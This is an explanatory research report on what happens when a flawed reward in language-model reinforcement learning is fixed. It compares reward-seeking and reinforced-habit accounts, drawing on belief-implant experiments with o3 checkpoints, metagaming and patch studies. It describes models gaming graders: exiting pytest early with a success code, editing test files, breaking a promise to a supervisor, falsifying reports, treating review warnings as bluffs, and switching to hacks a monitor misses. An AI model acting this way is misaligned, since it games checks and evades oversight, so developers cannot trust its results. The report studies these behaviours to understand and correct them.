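# What happens after a flawed reward is fixed: predictions of reward-seeking and of reinforced heuristics

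## A flawed reward, its correction and two accounts of the model

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is called the reward, and whatever computes it is the grader, which can be a suite of tests, a second model trained to judge answers (a reward model), or a human rater. Graders are imperfect, and models in training often find behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task. Developers call such behaviour a reward hack, or an exploit. They usually respond with a correction, which is a change to the grader so that the exploit no longer earns high reward. How the model behaves after the correction depends on what it learned while the exploit was still rewarded, and researchers disagree about what it learned.

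### A coding model that ends its tests early

Suppose a language model is learning to write programs. For each exercise, it submits a Python file, which the grader tests with pytest, a common testing tool. The submission passes if pytest exits with the status code for success. But pytest runs the submitted code inside its own process, so the code can end that process with the success code before pytest records any failing test. The grader then counts a wrong program as correct.

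In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation, along with two other loopholes. They trained four fairly small language models for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. In one version, the models were first given invented documents about how the testing environment works. The prompt during reinforcement learning didn't mention cheating, but all four models learned to cheat, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mainly by exiting early.

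Hu and colleagues also wrote a stricter grader, which loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly and compares the value it returns with the expected one. A program that quits early returns nothing, so it fails. They used this grader only to audit the models, never to reward them. Suppose that, once early exit has become common, the developers in our example replace the old grader with the strict one and continue training the same model.

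Developers do make corrections of this kind. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers ran each submitted patch in a separate environment so that any changes it made there could not affect the grader. A second model then read the passing submissions, and those it classified as hacks received zero reward. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the language model acting as judge wrongly accepted them. In follow-up experiments, adding a style check stopped this behavior.

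Some repairs fail, however. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a repair only if the new test, when run, accepts the reference solution and rejects the exploit. A language model's judgment that the test blocks the exploit still has to be checked this way. The same audit examined 873 recorded attempts from the training data of one coding model, and 19.4% had passed their tests with a patch that behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task. If an exploit still works after a repair, a model's continued use of it needs no special explanation. The two accounts below make different predictions only when the correction works.

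### How a reward changes a model

Hu and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, which belongs to the policy-gradient family of methods. These methods make sampled actions more likely in proportion to how much better than average they scored. GRPO takes its average from a small group: the model writes several answers to the same problem, the grader scores each one, and the algorithm computes an advantage for answer *i*,

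A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of answer *i* more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if A_i is negative.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard exercise. Seven are honest failures with reward 0, and one exits early and gets reward 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the early exit has an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure about −0.4. The update pushes the model strongly towards the early exit and mildly away from the other answers. If this happens on many exercises, an exploit the model used in one of eight attempts becomes its usual response.

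This procedure uses the reward only to multiply the update. The model does not receive the reward as an input, and it does not need a concept of reward for the update to work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the well-known example of an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. They describe the agent as exploiting its reward with no awareness of being graded.

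But a model trained this way can still represent reward. Language models often write out reasoning before they answer, and developers usually give them a single reward at the end. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that every step of the episode then has the same return (the sum of later rewards). If the model wrote "the checker only looks at the exit code", exited early and received a high reward, the update strengthens that sentence along with the code that followed it. A policy gradient can therefore reinforce a way of thinking about the grader as well as a habit.

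### The two accounts

On the reward-seeking account, the model ends the test program early because it believes the grader will reward it for doing so. Reward-seeking is terminal if the model values reward for its own sake, and instrumental if it pursues reward as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification by its developers.

On the reinforced-heuristic account, the model has learned a tendency to write an early exit when it meets a hard exercise with tests attached. Training strengthened this tendency because reward followed it. The model is not aiming at reward when it acts on the tendency.

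Højmark and colleagues define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour would change if its beliefs about the grader changed. A reward-seeker might work hard to make certain tests pass, but would redirect its effort if it learned that those tests no longer determined its reward. A model with a narrow hacking habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, would not necessarily do so. The definition covers both terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, since a model might reason about graders when writing code but rely on habits in ordinary conversation. A model could also combine the two within a single task.

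Much of the case for heuristics comes from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, whose 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot's computations at that moment are presumably about rubbish and bins, so the resulting update reinforces those computations. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no reason to seize the button, because thoughts about obtaining updates played no part in its earlier successes and so were never reinforced.

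Turner argued that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching goals and for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. He also compared training to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want genetic fitness.

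The argument is strongest for an agent trained from scratch. Turner noted in the essay that pretraining a language model first would change the computations that reinforcement learning starts with, but he had not tried to analyse how. He later conceded that a language model learns about reward, graders and reward hacking during pretraining, so thoughts about reward can already be present when the reward arrives, and by his own principle training can strengthen them. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make a model put the reward signal itself ahead of the task. His concession removes the objection that reward-seeking thoughts would arrive too late to be reinforced, but leaves open how often they occur and how well they compete with other thoughts.

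### The case for reward-seeking

One reason to expect reward-seekers to do well is that their motivation is simple. Over a long training run, a model meets many tasks and graders. It may exit early on one set of exercises, write down memorised answers on another and flatter a reward model on a third. Separate habits could produce all of this behaviour, but so could a single disposition to work out what the grader rewards and do it. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour the single disposition because it applies to every task and is reinforced on all of them, whereas a habit tied to one kind of exercise is reinforced only there. Terminal seeking is also simpler than instrumental seeking. An instrumental seeker needs extra reasoning about why reward serves its real goal, and it might gradually lose that reasoning if the reasoning never changes what it does in training.

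Turner had already addressed the argument about breadth. He granted that varied tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking "from a confluence of tasks", but replied that the same tasks select just as strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seekers or closely related models will arise. Its essay lists a patchwork of narrower motives as another way for a model to behave in the most highly rewarded way.

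Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a more direct argument in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that in a system that understands the world well, a policy of choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select the reward-seeking policy. In the coding example, each time early exit earns reward on an unsolved exercise, training favours seeking reward over trying to complete the task, but it favours a simple habit of exiting early equally. The flaw in the grader is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that the model is trying to do what its developers intended, but it is little help in determining whether the model seeks reward or has learned a habit of exiting early.

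### Why the accounts look alike while the flaw pays

As long as the old grader is in place, a reward-seeker exits early because it expects reward, and a model with the habit exits early out of habit. The submitted files can be identical, and the training signal cannot separate the two models either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of graders that make mistakes, writes the expected reward as p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of an accepted correct answer and p_H is the probability of an accepted hack. Only the total matters. If the reward cannot distinguish a correct answer from an accepted hack, it cannot distinguish two motives for the same hack. Any preference for one motive must come from something other than the reward, such as the model's pretraining or how easily gradient descent finds each motive.

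The rise and fall of an exploit during training does not show whether a model is seeking reward or following reinforced heuristics. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models trained with GRPO on coding problems had write access to their own tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and a further 3 for passing every test. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions mostly failed the rewritten versions, and they turned to solving the problems honestly. After about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again and succeeded. This pattern is consistent with reward-seeking, but the update rule by itself makes rewarded behaviour more common and unrewarded behaviour rarer, whatever the model is thinking.

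Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help. Hu and colleagues had another language model label the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. It judged the exploit to be hidden or disguised in nearly all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and in about 30% for the two Qwen models. So if the reasoning doesn't mention the grader, that is only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs about it. An explicit mention of reward is also ambiguous, because "to get a high reward" may just be a loose way of saying "to do well".

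### Three meanings of "fixing the reward"

The accounts come apart when the exploit stops paying, but "fixing the reward" can refer to three different events:

- the grader changes;
- the model learns that the grader has changed;
- the model trains further on the new grader.

Changing the grader does not by itself change the model's behavior. The parameters stay the same, and if the inputs do too, the model will go on exiting early at the same rate. Both accounts agree on this, because a reward-seeker with no information about the correction would still act as if the old grader were in place. But a correction may leave visible traces, for instance if pytest disappears from the working directory. A reward-seeker could infer from this that the rules have changed, while a habit triggered by the presence of pytest could fail to activate. Developers who want to learn something from the correction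 would need to keep such cues constant.

The two accounts differ most sharply in what they predict when the model learns of the change. The developers could state the change in the prompt, let the model read the new grading script, or use synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents that treat a claim as true, to change what it believes. None of these methods penalises early exits. A model that exits early only to obtain reward should stop if it accepts the news, while the news should make little difference to a model that exits early out of habit, although a statement in the prompt might also work as an instruction not to cheat.

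Further training on the new grader should reduce the exploit on either account, but in different ways. On the heuristic account, each update weakens the habit a little, at a rate that depends on how often the model still tries the exploit and what else it samples. On the reward-seeking account, training can also change the model's belief about the grader. If it does, early exits should decline across all the exercises that belief covers, including those not yet used in the new training.

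In practice, these events tend to happen together. Developers patch the grader and resume training, and the model may learn of the change during training, from error messages or from the updates themselves. Both accounts predict that the rate of early exits will fall after such a patch. Telling the accounts apart would require informing the model of the change without training it, or training it on some exercises and testing it on others.

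A reward-seeker that has lost one source of reward has a motive to look for others. It could find new exploits or turn to reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that computes, stores or delivers the reward. How far it goes will depend on its abilities and on what it expects to get away with. A reinforced heuristic gives the model no such motive. It should undergo extinction, the decline of a learned behaviour once it stops being rewarded, but it may leave a context-bound residue, where the exploit persists in some situations after vanishing in others. The table sets out the two accounts in their pure forms.

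| After a correction that works | Terminal reward-seeking | Reinforced heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns of the change but has no further training | Fast retargeting: the exploit stops because the belief has changed | Persistence: the exploit continues at about the old rate |
| The model trains on the new grader | A broad drop once the belief changes | Slow extinction as updates accumulate |
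| Other loopholes remain | A search for new exploits | No search, though old habits may happen to fit a new loophole |
| The model can reach the grader or the stored reward | Tampering, if the model expects it to pay | No tampering, unless earlier training rewarded something similar |
| The model meets situations that the new training left out | No exploit wherever the model believes the new grader applies | Context-bound residue |

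## Fast retargeting when beliefs about the reward change

In the coding example, a model that exits early only to get reward should stop once it believes the exploit is no longer the best way to get it. How much its belief must change depends on how much reward it could get by other means, and the change can be surprisingly large.

### When switching pays

Suppose the model is working on a hard exercise and isn't sure which grader will score it. Let q be the probability it gives to the old grader, which accepts early exits, and let s be its chance of passing with an honest attempt. To keep things simple, assume that an early exit always earns 1 under the old grader and 0 under the strict one, and that an honest attempt passes with probability s under either. Then

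expected reward from exiting early = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

expected reward from an honest attempt = s

A model that picks the option with the higher expected reward exits early whenever q is greater than s.

Suppose s is 0.05 and the model starts out nearly certain that the old grader is still in use, with q at 0.95. Exiting early is then worth nineteen times as much as trying. The developers then announce the correction. If the announcement lowers q to 0.02, the model should switch to honest attempts at once. If it lowers q only to 0.2, the model thinks the correction has probably happened but still exits early, because a 0.2 chance of reward is better than a 0.05 chance.

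On an easy exercise, where s is 0.9, the same model gives up the exploit once q falls below 0.9. A reward-seeker that is half convinced the reward has changed would therefore stop cheating on exercises it can usually solve but keep cheating on those it rarely can. A penalty for the exploit raises the threshold. If the strict grader gives −1 for an early exit instead of 0, the expected reward from exiting is 2q − 1, and the model gives up the exploit on the hard exercise once q falls below 0.525.

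A capable model may not have to choose between the exploit and an honest answer. It could write a program that exits early if pytest is running and otherwise returns its honest answer. The expected reward of that program is q + (1 − q)s, which is higher than that of the honest attempt alone for any q above zero. So we should expect a clean switch only where the two exclude each other, or where trying the exploit has a downside.

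The account requires only that a language model's behaviour shifts roughly as it would if the model were comparing the options in this way, whether or not it does these calculations.

### Why an exploit can outlast the news

A reward-seeker that doesn't know of the correction will go on exiting early, as if out of habit, and so will one that hears the news and distrusts it. Suppose developers who have installed the strict grader always announce it, and the model thinks that developers who have kept the old one would bluff with probability b. By Bayes' rule, its belief after the announcement is

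q = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.05)

If b is 0.1, q is still about 0.66 and the exploit remains the better bet. The announcement would bring q below 0.05 only if the model believed bluffs were rarer than about one in 360. An exploit that persists after an announcement is therefore weak evidence of habit unless someone has checked what the model believes.

This is a practical difficulty because recent models do treat statements about graders with suspicion. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote prompts containing a short Python exercise and a note that the grader rewarded one coding style while another party, either users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Each prompt had a paired version with the preferences swapped. They gave these prompts to an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the reinforcement learning of o3,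 one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Both checkpoints moved towards whichever style the grader was said to reward.

The sizes of the shifts were hard to interpret, however. When the note was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint shifted more than the late one, although the researchers expected reward-seeking to grow with training. When the note was in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in its two comparisons. When the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a "subtle bug", the same comparisons gave −9 and −5. Some transcripts raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap. Clear cases were rare, and the late checkpoint was also generally worse at following prompt instructions, so suspicion probably only partly explains its smaller shift. Højmark and colleagues concluded that a prompt can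 detect reward-seeking but can't reliably measure how much of it there is.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their main experiment instead changed the belief by synthetic document finetuning. The researchers wrote a description of a world in which the intended belief was true. A language model extracted facts from the description and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents. This changes the model's parameters, so "no further training" has to mean no further training on reward. No grader scored the model's own actions at any point.

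The documents described what the grader and the other parties preferred, and never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply copy behaviour from them. The preferences concerned three matters of Python style that don't affect whether a program works:

- building a list with a comprehension, which is a compact one-line form, or with an explicit loop;
- single or double quotation marks;
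- catching errors and carrying on, or stopping at once when something goes wrong.

The researchers first implanted one party's preference at a time, but this method failed. When they tested it on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, the style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they were inferring one party's preference from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. It could also affect a model that only wants to help its user, since the model might infer what users like from the grader's taste.

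They therefore made the parties disagree. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a style, such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader and D is the opposing party, which can be users, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law. The first term is how often the copy that thinks the grader wants f produces f, and the second is how often the other copy produces f. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed the opposing party would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

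The subtraction should also largely cancel any effect of salience. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, but both copies read about comprehensions and loops in equal amounts. The model also can't hedge as it could with the early exit, because a single list can't be built both ways at once.

For most comparisons across tasks, the researchers converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. A rise from 90% to 99% then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 59%. Without this conversion, a style that a model already used almost every time could show only a small effect.

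### Testing the measure on models with known aims

To test whether the gap reflects whom a model is trying to please, the researchers finetuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. For example, with the grader-pleasing version, the gap in favor of the grader over users was 81 points on comprehensions.

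On the three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users disagreed. Unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader on all four sets. Finetuning moved the gap towards users every time, but not far enough to reverse it on these three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the particular model, which had learned its role least well, and they report that more varied training data shrank the grader's advantage. That seems plausible, but the result suggests that the gap is a better measure of how a model has changed than of where it stands in absolute terms. The three versions also learned from fairly few examples, so they may be a poor stand-in for a disposition that forms over a long run of reinforcement learning.

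### Grader-following during o3's training

The researchers in the o3 experiment looked for a change using four checkpoints from a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three styles, six pairs of parties and both directions of each disagreement. They then recorded the style of the code that these copies wrote on 14 sets of tasks.

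Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000, to three decimal places, in all three comparisons. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences.

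The increase was clear on short Python exercises, but on a set of longer agentic coding exercises the probability of an increase was only between 0.60 and 0.81. On coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The whole trend comes from a single training run.

Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoints were better at recalling the implanted facts, which they did mention more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison involving the grader. But on the ten task sets they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check rests on a small and unusual sample. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because the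 later checkpoint had the larger gap even among answers of similar length.

Experience of training may also make it easier for a model to believe that graders care about quotation marks than that company leaders do. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for every party, with no particular advantage for the grader. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how fully it absorbed the claim.

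### Keeping or breaking a promise

A further experiment tested a higher-stakes choice than coding style, between honesty and finishing the task. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards task completion at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy learned the opposite. The test was a coding task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

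| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour is the study's closest example of fast retargeting after a correction. It broke the promise about 87% of the time before the finetuning. Finetuning on documents about a grader that rewards honesty reduced this to 9%, although no one had penalised the model for breaking a promise. A fixed habit of finishing the task by any means should have been much less sensitive to what each party wanted.

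Salience may have affected these results too. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The fall to 9% may therefore be partly due to the documents' subject, and not only to the belief about the grader. The difference between the two copies is a better measure of the belief's effect, because both were given documents about honesty. In a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, this difference was similarly small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

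### Models that had learned to cheat

The researchers also applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b and a version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood Research had trained both by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

The grader gap on comprehensions in short Python exercises, averaged over the three opposing parties, was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research already had the impression that its gpt-oss model had internalized the training more and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the larger increase for gpt-oss.

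gpt-oss-120b already had the 33-point lean before anyone taught it to cheat, so only the rise above that level can be attributed to Redwood's training. Kimi's rise is smaller and therefore less certain, because each rate comes from a single finetuning run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by up to 6 points. They consider this a lower bound on the noise because the five runs shared most of their documents. However, Kimi's gap also widened on the other two styles.

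The documents never mentioned test files. If training had taught these models only a habit of editing tests, as the simplest version of the heuristic account holds, there would be no obvious reason for their choice of quotation marks and their way of building lists to follow the grader's preferences more closely than before. But the experiment measured only style, so it doesn't settle why the models cheat. A model can be sensitive to the grader's style preferences and still edit test files out of habit.

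### What a large gap leaves open

A large grader gap doesn't show whether a model seeks reward terminally or instrumentally, since the definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both. In the early-exit example, both kinds of reward-seeker would compare the same two numbers and switch at the same point. They would behave differently only where reward stopped serving the instrumental seeker's other goal, for instance once no grader had any power over the model.

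A model could also follow the grader without wanting reward in either sense. One of the sample documents describes graders who treat comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise in Python, and a model that only wanted to write good code might take such a grader for a competent judge. The contrast with a second party weakens this explanation, since the opposing documents give their own reasons for the other style, but doesn't rule it out. The promise-breaking result is harder to explain this way, because a conscientious programmer seems unlikely to come to regard deceiving a supervisor as a mark of quality.

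A small gap is also ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they acknowledge that on a new model they couldn't tell a lack of reward-seeking from a badly implanted belief. Models that could state the grader's preference when asked didn't always recall it while coding. This is another case of the uninformed reward-seeker, and asking the model directly wouldn't reveal it.

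### Reasoning about graders in o3

If the late o3 checkpoint acts on beliefs about its grader, we might expect those beliefs to appear in its written reasoning. OpenAI examined the same stretch of training in a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as how a hidden test might score the answer.

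This reasoning became more common during training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no tasks of that kind. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often. In one environment, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

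However, the model's reasoning did not predict its actions well. In a test where it could falsify its answers to a safety review board, the model considered more and more possibilities about what the task rewarded, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI found the reasoning so elaborate that it was hard to tell even whether the model thought it was in training. OpenAI also warns that metagaming may be hard to classify as terminal or instrumental.

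Later alignment training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% by the time o3 was deployed. In the test with falsified reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well there or had stopped writing the old reasons down.

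### Odd or even

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test with no story. Researchers who had studied the same o3 run asked the model for a number, added a hint that disobeying the instruction would be rewarded, and measured how often the model followed the hint. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late checkpoint answered 4.

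The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, and also more often than the finished o3. One might suspect that a hint this conspicuous would sway any model, or that the model was confused about what it was supposed to do. The researchers varied the prompt to find out:

- They renamed the reward field. The model didn't follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", and over training it became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade".
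- They wrote the hint in an esoteric programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.
- They stated that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. The late checkpoint still did so some of the time.
- They added that a certain percentage of answers would be checked against the user's instructions. This had some effect, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain.
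- They warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. This didn't bring the rate down to zero either.

The renaming is the most useful of these for deciding between the two accounts. The hint was just as conspicuous under the name "cost", so a habit of obeying stray hints should have persisted after the change. A narrower habit of responding to words like "score" and "grade" would still fit the result.

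By the earlier arithmetic, a reward-seeker can have reason to keep following the hint under the threat of checks, so persistence need not be a sign of habit. Suppose the model believes the hint, so it expects no reward for an obedient answer, and suppose an answer that fails a check also earns nothing. Even with 99% of answers checked, following the hint has an expected reward of 0.01, against zero for obeying. A reward-seeker would stop only if being caught carried a penalty or if it expected some reward for obeying. When warned of human review, the model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff because there would be too many answers for anyone to read, which fits the distrustful reward-seeker described above.

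People disagreed in the comments on the post about what sort of reward-seeker the model might be. One commenter took the behaviour as a sign that the model cares about reward within the current task, arguing that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be foolish to reveal itself through such a crude trick, which developers can easily train away. One of the post's authors disagreed and thought the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is". The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint, so it wasn't knowingly giving itself away. Being caught in a toy test was also unlikely to lead to the kind of retraining that a scheming model would fear. The author added that a model with a long-term goal might come to rely on a heuristic of seeking reward because this had worked so well in training, without thinking of the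 goal each time.

They also disagreed about why the finished o3 followed the hint less often. The commenter guessed that safety training had made it behave better mostly for the right reasons. The author replied that o3 still exploits rewards in real use, and that part of the improvement comes from o3 recognising when it is being tested.

The author's argument about motive seems stronger than the commenter's, which depends on what a scheming model would expect to lose by following the hint. Nobody measured that. But the suggestion about a heuristic of going for reward also makes the two accounts in this report harder to distinguish. Reinforcement would produce such a heuristic, as one would expect from Turner's argument, and the heuristic would still redirect the model's behaviour whenever the model's beliefs about the grader changed.

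### Beliefs about a real exploit

Neither the belief study nor the toy environment involved fixing a reward that the model had exploited. In the style experiments, the grader's preferences existed only in invented documents, and in the toy environment the reward was a line in the prompt. OpenAI reports that successful reward hacking was very rare throughout the part of o3's training it examined, so the o3 checkpoints had little rewarded hacking to unlearn. These experiments support the claim that a model's choices can follow its beliefs about the grader when no particular choice has been strongly reinforced.

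News about the grader may not fully stop a model from exiting early if doing so has been rewarded on hundreds of exercises. By then the model could have both a belief that exiting is rewarded and a habit of exiting, and the news would remove only the belief. Redwood Research's models would be suitable for testing this because they had practised a real exploit. After finetuning on the style documents, the gpt-oss version still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, against 16% for the unmodified model. That is not evidence of habit, because nothing in those documents suggested that cheating had stopped working. A direct test would give the same model documents describing a grader that discards edited test files and rejects special-cased answers, then count how often it still cheats. A fuller design, discussed later, would vary the belief and the actual reward separately. What happens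 when training continues on a changed reward is a separate question.

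## The search for new exploits after a patch

Suppose the developers in the coding example install the strict grader and resume training. Programs that exit early now fail. But the strict grader still compares outputs on a fixed list of inputs, so a program that checks for those inputs and returns memorised answers would pass. Suppose such programs are common after a few hundred more steps. On the reward-seeking account, the model lost one source of reward and looked for another. However, the update rule could produce the same outcome even if the model never looked for a new source of reward.

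Developers often have to repair their graders more than once. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, counts 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, though some repaired broken tasks rather than loopholes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers collected the behaviours a model had exploited in a clinical setting and used them to train a new reward model. Training against it led to hacking again, mostly of different kinds.

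### Deliberate search and selection

In deliberate search, the model reasons about what the repaired grader fails to check and tries something that might get past it, before any such attempt has earned reward. In selection, an exploit happens to appear through ordinary variation among the model's answers, the grader rewards it, and the training update makes it more common. The two can also combine, when the model finds an exploit by search and selection then makes it more common. In each case, the exploit's share of the answers rises along a similar curve, so the rise is weak evidence about how the exploit arose.

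Selection can explain why the new exploit appears just after the patch, even if the model doesn't know that anything has changed. Suppose that, under the old grader, seven of eight programs written for an exercise exit early and the eighth returns memorised answers. All eight pass, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the eighth program. Under the strict grader, the first seven score 0 and the eighth scores 1, which gives the eighth an advantage of about +2.6.

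Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how well simple frequencies predict which exploit will take hold. They trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems, and used other language models as judges. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, the researchers measured how often the model produced it before reinforcement learning (p) and how often the judge accepted it (a). They then calculated

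exposure = N × p × a

where N is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their runs. If 4% of the answers are of a certain kind and the judge accepts half of them, that exploit earns about five rewards per step. At 1%, it earns about 1.3.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the first one in only six of those runs. The researchers then simulated a patch by repeating four runs with one kind of answer blocked from the start. They had recorded beforehand which exploit they expected to take hold first in each, and they were right in three of the four. In the two runs where the patch blocked the original exploit, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

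Selection is enough to explain those two runs, though a developer watching them might have thought that the model was looking for a way around the patch. But selection can reinforce an exploit only if the model first tries it. The untrained model produced such empty answers only 19 times in 174,760, so the researchers had to teach it all 14 kinds by finetuning. In control runs without this finetuning, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. Deliberate search would matter most for exploits that a model hardly ever produces by chance.

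An exploit that seems new after a patch may also be the old one, still working because the patch failed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model classified seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one of them was.

### Penalising only the exploits a monitor detects

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that block some exploits and leave others. In their main environment, from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model must combine given integers into a target number. The model returns its solution with a copy of the test function, and it earns full reward if the solution passes that copy. It can cheat by returning a test that accepts anything, removing the check on how the integers are used, or substituting an easier problem. The researchers' monitor detected only the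 first of these.

Without a penalty, Qwen3-8B learned to return empty tests in most attempts. With a penalty for every detected hack, it never returned empty tests, but it removed the check on the integers in about 26% of attempts. The monitor did not detect these removals, so developers who relied on it would have seen a hack rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Selection could explain this apparent evasion. The researchers had first finetuned the model on data that included hacks, and it removed the check in 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, with a batch of 256 answers, each step would include about four such attempts.

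Another result from Ward and colleagues fits the arithmetic of the eight answers. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters that developers can later remove. During this training, the model kept returning empty tests, and the undetectable hacks did not spread. They suggest that an undetectable hack has a smaller advantage when the model is already earning reward from a detectable one.

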